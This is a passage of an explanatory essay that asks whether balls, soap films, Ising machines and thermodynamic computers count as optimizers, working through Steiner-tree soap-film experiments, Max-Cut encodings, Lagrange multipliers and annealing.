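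Minsky then undermines the distinction himself. He says the eighteenth-century physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert showed that one can predict a rolling ball's behaviour perfectly by treating the ball as a difference-engine whose goal is to reduce its own energy. Minsky concludes that it is futile to ask whether difference-engines "really" want anything, and that people should use the word "goal" wherever it simplifies a description.

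This abandons the condition too quickly. Someone can predict the ball's motion as if the ball contained a description of low energy, but no part of the ball stores one. In a real difference-engine, a person can find the stored description and replace it, and the system will then pursue something else. A stored description also makes the robot so easy to retarget. The condition therefore has a physical basis, and it excludes the ball. Like Okasha's similar condition, it has the drawback that a tree qualifies only if its genes describe the adult form.

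### Whether degrees answer the charge

Treating optimization as a matter of degree is a fair reply to anyone who objects only because the ball counts. Ice has a low temperature, and nobody thinks this makes the concept of temperature too broad. Bedau would resist the comparison for goals, since he thinks a marble and a woodpecker differ in kind, but his argument isn't about optimization.

Temperature can rank any two objects, but robustness gives a clear ranking only when two systems have the same target and one survives every disturbance that the other does. Flint's ball and robot meet this condition if the only disturbances are pushes and barriers. They don't if a fault can reverse the robot's goal, because then the ball alone sometimes succeeds where the robot fails.

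Systems with different targets, such as the copper bar and the robot, can't be ranked until somebody chooses which disturbances to count and how to weight them. Somebody could easily choose so that the bar comes last, but that choice would rest on a prior belief that the bar hardly optimizes. Ranking by retargetability puts the bar near the bottom without such a choice, but it also puts the tree below the thermostat.

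The appeal to degrees mostly restates the objection. Critics said that the definition counts the metal bar. The reply is that the bar counts only weakly, but nobody has supplied a general scale that gives "weakly" a definite meaning. According to *Defining optimization*, people tend to feel that they "know it when they see it", and Flint's judgement that the lone ball is a weak case seems to rely partly on the same feeling.

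A scale is easy to construct for a narrower purpose. An engineer who needs balls to stay centred in bowls on a ship can list the tilts, knocks and breakdowns to expect, and measure how often the ball reaches the centre with and without a robot. The result would show whether the robot is worth installing on that ship, but the engineer couldn't use it to compare either system with a copper bar.

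## Machines that solve problems by settling

The engineer on the ship wants the balls to rest in the middle of their bowls and doesn't use their positions for anything else. Some devices settle in much the same way, but people build them so that the resting state gives the solution to a problem, such as how to join several towns with the least cable. Physicists and engineers readily say that these devices optimize. If they are right but a ball in a bowl doesn't optimize, the difference must lie either in the physics or in how people use it.

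### Soap films between pegs

One of the simplest such devices is a pair of parallel glass plates with pegs between them. When someone dips it in soapy water and lifts it out, a film stretches from peg to peg. The film's energy is proportional to its area. Because the plates are a fixed distance d apart, the area depends only on the total length L of the pattern seen from above:

E = 2γdL

where γ is the surface tension and the factor of 2 reflects the film's two surfaces. The film therefore loses energy as it shortens.

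A Steiner tree is the shortest network that joins a given set of points, with extra junctions allowed. The corners of a triangle with 10 cm sides can be joined by two of the sides, which total 20 cm, or by three lines that meet in the middle, which total only 17.3 cm.

The problem is hard when there are many points. No known method solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the number of points, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Bringsjord and Taylor argued in *P=NP* (2004) that one must exist, because soap films settle quickly and an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate classical physics.

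In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes testing the claim about soap films. He bought two 8-by-9-inch glass plates, cut thin copper rods into one-inch pegs, and took problems with three to seven points from a public collection. With three or four pegs, the film usually formed the shortest network, but not always. It failed more often with more pegs, though Aaronson gives no success rates. Dipping the same pegs again could produce a different network. Some films left a peg unconnected, and others contained triangular bubbles, which never occur in a Steiner tree. A few started too long and slowly shortened, which could take about ten seconds even with four or five pegs.

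*On Measurement and Computation* (2011) likewise reports that the method works for fewer than about five points and fails for ten or more. *Steiner trees and spanning trees in six-pin soap films* (2008) shows several different films for six pins at the corners of a regular hexagon.

Misplaced pegs and unsteady hands may explain some of the failures, but a film can stop at the wrong network even without such errors. With four pegs at the corners of a rectangle 10 cm long and 8 cm wide, the shortest network has a central line parallel to the long sides, with two arms at each end, and measures 23.9 cm. Another network has its central line parallel to the short sides and measures 25.3 cm. To change from the longer network to the shorter one, the film's central line would first have to shrink to nothing, leaving an X 25.6 cm long. Every small change to the 25.3 cm network makes it longer, so the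 film stays there. Aaronson compares such a film to a rock in a mountain crevice, which could reach lower ground only by rolling uphill first.

Flint put every hollow of his valley in the target set, and by the same reasoning the film's target set includes both networks. But someone who wants the least cable has a smaller target set, containing only the 23.9 cm network. The film can therefore succeed as an optimizing system and still settle into the longer network, which is the wrong answer for that person.

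### Writing a problem into couplings

The pegs can pose only one kind of problem. An Ising machine, named after a mathematical model of magnetism, is more versatile. It consists of many elements that each settle into one of two states, +1 or −1, with adjustable couplings between them. Mohseni, McMahon and Byrnes (2022), in *Ising machines*, write the energy as

H = Σ J_ij s_i s_j

where s_i is the state of element i, J_ij is the strength of the coupling between elements i and j, and the sum counts each pair once. (They also allow a term that favours one state of a single element.) A positive coupling lowers the energy when two elements are in opposite states and raises it when they are in the same state.

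Suppose a host has two tables and three guests who dislike each other. The dislike between Ann and Ben has strength 3, between Ann and Cara 2, and between Ben and Cara 1. The host wants to maximize the total dislike between guests at different tables. This is a case of the Max-Cut problem, a standard test for Ising machines. The host encodes it by assigning one of the machine's elements to each guest and setting the coupling between each pair to the strength of their dislike.

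With two tables and three guests, at least two guests have to sit together, so the couplings can't all be satisfied. The possible arrangements are:

| Arrangement | Energy H | Dislike between the tables |
|---|---|---|
| All at one table | 6 | 0 |
| Cara alone | 0 | 3 |
| Ben alone | −2 | 4 |
| Ann alone | −4 | 5 |

The lowest-energy configuration leaves only the weakest coupling unsatisfied. If the machine settles into it, the host finds Ann's element in one state and the other two in the opposite state, and so seats Ann at either table and the other two guests together at the other one.

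### Settling by losing power

The elements can be electrical or optical oscillators, with opposite phases representing the two states. *Physics Successfully Implements Lagrange Multiplier Optimization*, by Vadlamani, Xiao and Yablonovitch, explains why such a network settles into a low-energy arrangement. The explanation starts from the principle that some physical systems settle where they dissipate the least power their constraints allow.

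When a current of 3 amperes divides between parallel resistors of 1 and 2 ohms, 2 amperes flow through the 1-ohm resistor and 1 ampere flows through the 2-ohm resistor. If I₁ and I₂ are these two currents, the power lost as heat is I₁² + 2I₂², or 6 watts. This is the minimum for a total of 3 amperes; an even split would lose 6.75 watts.

Mathematicians solve such constrained problems with Lagrange multipliers. At the best point, the slope of the function f is proportional to the slope of the constraint g:

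∇f = λ∇g

The factor λ is the multiplier. For the resistors, this gives 2I₁ = λ and 4I₂ = λ, so I₁ is twice I₂ and λ is 4. Physically, the multiplier is twice the voltage across the resistors.

For the seating problem, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the amplitudes of Ann's, Ben's and Cara's oscillators. If each oscillator also loses some energy on its own, the total dissipation might be, in arbitrary units,

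P = 5(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) + 2(3x₁x₂ + 2x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)

When every amplitude is +1 or −1, P equals 15 + 2H, so the best seating plan is also the one that dissipates the least. But without a power supply all the amplitudes die away to zero, where P is zero and there is no answer to read. Amplifiers prevent this by feeding power in. The constraint is that x_i² = 1 for each oscillator, and the function that includes it is

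L = P + Σ λ_i(1 − x_i²)

Vadlamani and colleagues show that each amplifier's gain acts as the multiplier λ_i. With Ann alone, the slope of L is zero when the gains are 0 for her oscillator, 3 for Ben's and 4 for Cara's. These gains add up to 7, which is the power this arrangement dissipates. Ann's oscillator needs no gain because both of its couplings already push it towards its present state.

If an engineer slowly and equally raises the gain on all three oscillators, the pattern with the smallest losses appears first. Here it appears at a gain of about 1.8, with amplitudes in the ratio 1 to −0.82 to −0.37, and these signs already put Ann alone. In larger problems, the signs of the first pattern may not give the best answer. Vadlamani and colleagues describe such machines as performing local steepest descent, much like the heavily damped ball, and acknowledge that the machines can get stuck.

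### How heat helps a machine out of a trap

Four guests are enough to create a trap. Suppose Ann and Ben dislike each other with strength 1, Ben and Cara with strength 2, Cara and Dan with strength 1, and Dan and Ann with strength 2. If Ann and Ben share one table and Cara and Dan share the other, the energy is −2. Moving any one guest raises it to 0, but swapping Ben and Cara lowers it to −6, the lowest possible value. A machine that changes one element at a time, and only when the change lowers the energy, would therefore stay at −2.

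Heat can free the machine from a trap. According to Mohseni and colleagues, a system at temperature T occupies each state with a probability proportional to exp(−H/k_BT) at equilibrium. In the three-guest problem, the machine is in one of the two best states 66% of the time when k_BT is 2, 87% when it is 1 and 98% when it is 0.5. Lower temperatures make the best states more likely but traps harder to escape. Under a common rule for simulating such systems, the machine accepts a step that raises H by 2 with probability exp(−2/k_BT), which is 14% when k_BT is 1 but about one in 22,000 when it is 0.2.

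Annealing is a compromise in which the temperature starts high and gradually falls. Geman and Geman proved that it is certain to reach the lowest energy eventually if the temperature falls in inverse proportion to the logarithm of time. But on that schedule, halving the temperature requires squaring the number of steps, so a machine that reaches some temperature after a thousand steps needs a million to reach half of it and a trillion to reach a quarter.

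Heat at room temperature does not help the soap film in the rectangle in this way. With plates 2.5 cm apart and a typical surface tension of 0.025 newtons per metre, stretching the film into the X takes about 3.6 microjoules, nearly 10¹⁵ times k_BT.

Natural proteins usually fold reliably. Aaronson attributes this to natural selection, which probably favoured proteins without traps where folding could get stuck, since misfolding can harm an organism. He sees no reason why an artificial protein that encoded a hard problem would fold as reliably.

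### What recent machines have solved

Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025), in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, describe a machine built largely at Microsoft. Sixteen tiny lamps represent the variables, a panel of adjustable pixels encodes the couplings by dimming the light, and detectors add up the light that gets through. Analog electronics then set the lamps' new brightness, and the cycle repeats about every 20 nanoseconds until the signals stop changing. The update rule includes a multiple of the previous change, as in the heavy-ball method.

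The team tested the machine on 100 artificial problems with 16 variables. When every variable had two values, it reached the best possible score within 1,000 samples. When some variables were continuous, it reached at least 95% of the best possible score. On eight-variable problems derived from real financial transactions, it succeeded every time, while quantum hardware succeeded 40–60% of the time on the same problems.

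These results, published in *Nature*, don't show that the machine outperforms an ordinary computer. Sixteen two-valued variables allow only 65,536 combinations, and a laptop can check them all. The team also reported solving most of a set of far larger problems much faster than Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, but it did so with a digital simulation of the machine.

A different design, the coherent Ising machine, uses pulses of light as its elements. *A versatile large-scale coherent Ising machine* (Zhang, Li and Zhu, 2026) highlights work in which one of these machines solved Max-Cut problems with 100 elements in 55% of attempts. No computer could check all 10³⁰ combinations one by one, though ordinary algorithms don't have to. If the attempts are independent, six of them have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one success.

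The number of elements alone is a poor measure of a problem's difficulty. One test in *Spatially multiplexed opto-electronic Ising machine with single-shot parallel readout of 100,000 spins* (2026) uses a square grid whose best arrangement is known in advance to be a checkerboard. The standard of success also varies. According to *SUANPAN*, it is common practice to accept any answer that reaches 87.8% of the lowest energy for a problem with 1,024 elements.

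Some Ising machines do not settle physically. *A comprehensive benchmark of an Ising machine on the Max-Cut problem* (2025) tests Fujitsu's Digital Annealer, a chip that runs a version of simulated annealing. The energy that falls is a number the chip calculates, not the physical energy of its circuits.

Thermodynamic computers, by contrast, rely on heat directly. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (Whitelam, 2026) defines their computation as the natural evolution of a physical system in contact with a heat bath. Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues (2023), in *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications*, built one from eight coupled electrical circuits and used it to invert matrices. The principle can be seen in a ball in a parabolic bowl of stiffness k. Heat makes the ball's position fluctuate with variance k_BT/k, so measuring the variance gives the reciprocal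 of k. With eight coupled variables, the stiffness becomes a matrix, and the way the variables fluctuate together gives its inverse.

The answer here is the spread of the readings, not a resting place, so a single reading is almost useless. Estimating one variance to within about 1% takes about 20,000 independent readings. Any energy saving is also unproven. In *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026) call the advantage a hypothesis and work out how energy, time and accuracy trade off.

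### The case that the ball lacks only a user

A soap film shortens whether or not anyone wants a Steiner tree. Suppose a technician sets the couplings of an Ising machine to encode a seating problem and starts it, but the display fails before anyone sees the result. The next morning a colleague repairs the display and reads the seating plan. It would be odd to say that the optimization happened in the morning, since the machine's elements had been in their final states all night.

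The technician didn't know the answer either. People supplied the problem, but the machine's dynamics determined which plan it settled on. Vadlamani and colleagues take this view when they write that it "has been overlooked that physics itself does optimization" as systems evolve normally.

The couplings needn't come from a person. Spin glasses are magnetic materials with conflicting interactions between their atoms. Finding their lowest-energy state is the same kind of problem an Ising machine is used to solve, and they also relax towards low energy. So if an Ising machine optimizes because of how it settles, a spin glass does too.

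With a ball, there may be nothing to encode. A builder who wants to know where to put the drain in a shower floor can set down a marble and see where it stops. *How to Compute Using Quantum Walks* (2020) allows for a system that simulates itself, so that encoding and decoding change nothing, and the marble fits this description. The builder gains information, as do the people in Bedau's example who use a marble as an instrument, but the marble would have rolled to the same spot even if nobody had been using it to learn anything.

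This argument shows that reading the result doesn't cause the convergence, but not that the ball is just like an Ising machine without a user. The machine is also built with couplings that someone can reset for another problem, which makes it far more retargetable than a bowl.

### The case that person and device optimize together

*When does a physical system compute?* (2013) argues that the same physical process can be a computation on one occasion and not on another, because a system computes only if something encodes data into it and decodes the result. Others can check whether this happens, so computing isn't a matter of opinion, and the encoding and decoding need not be intentional. *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing* (2015) accordingly defines physical computing as the use of a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract calculation.

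The seating plan shows why one might apply this to optimization. If the numbers 3, 2 and 1 measure how much the guests like each other, and the host wants to keep friends together, the resting state with Ann alone is the worst plan. The machine settles in the same way, with low dissipation, under either reading of the numbers, but whether it has solved the host's problem depends on what the host encoded. Similarly, the 25.3 cm soap film is a mistake only for someone who wanted the shortest network.

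A defender of the physical view can accept this and reply that it concerns solving problems, the mathematical use of "optimization", and that the machine still optimizes in Flint's sense. This is a good reply, because requiring encoding and decoding would also exclude Flint's tree, which grows without anyone reading an answer from it, and because the 2013 paper proposes its condition for computing, not for optimization.

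But a user can also change where the whole system ends up. Suppose the film in the rectangle forms the shorter network in 40% of dips. A person who dips the plates ten times, measures each film and keeps a drawing of the shortest has a 99.4% chance of recording the shorter network. The film alone can stop at either network, but the person and the plates together tend towards the shorter one, so their target set is smaller. They also get past a barrier that holds the film. An observer could see this without asking what the person wants, so it meets Flint's wish for a physical test.

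Much of the success of real machines comes from such work. Kalinin and colleagues simplified a problem with 46 transactions to 41 variables, which was still too many for their machine. They then split it into smaller problems and used each solution to set up the next, reaching the best overall answer in seven rounds. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) makes the related point that, in computing, the encoding, the device and the decoding must all work correctly to solve the user's problem.

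The user in this argument needn't be a person. A motor could dip the plates while a camera measured the films and a computer recorded the shortest. The argument depends on something comparing the results and trying again, a kind of selection that a single film or ball doesn't perform.

How much the user contributes therefore depends on the landscape. In a smooth bowl with one hollow, the marble reaches the lowest point by itself, and the user only has to look. On a shower floor with several hollows, the marble stops in whichever one it rolls into, so the user has to release it from different places and compare the hollows to find the lowest.
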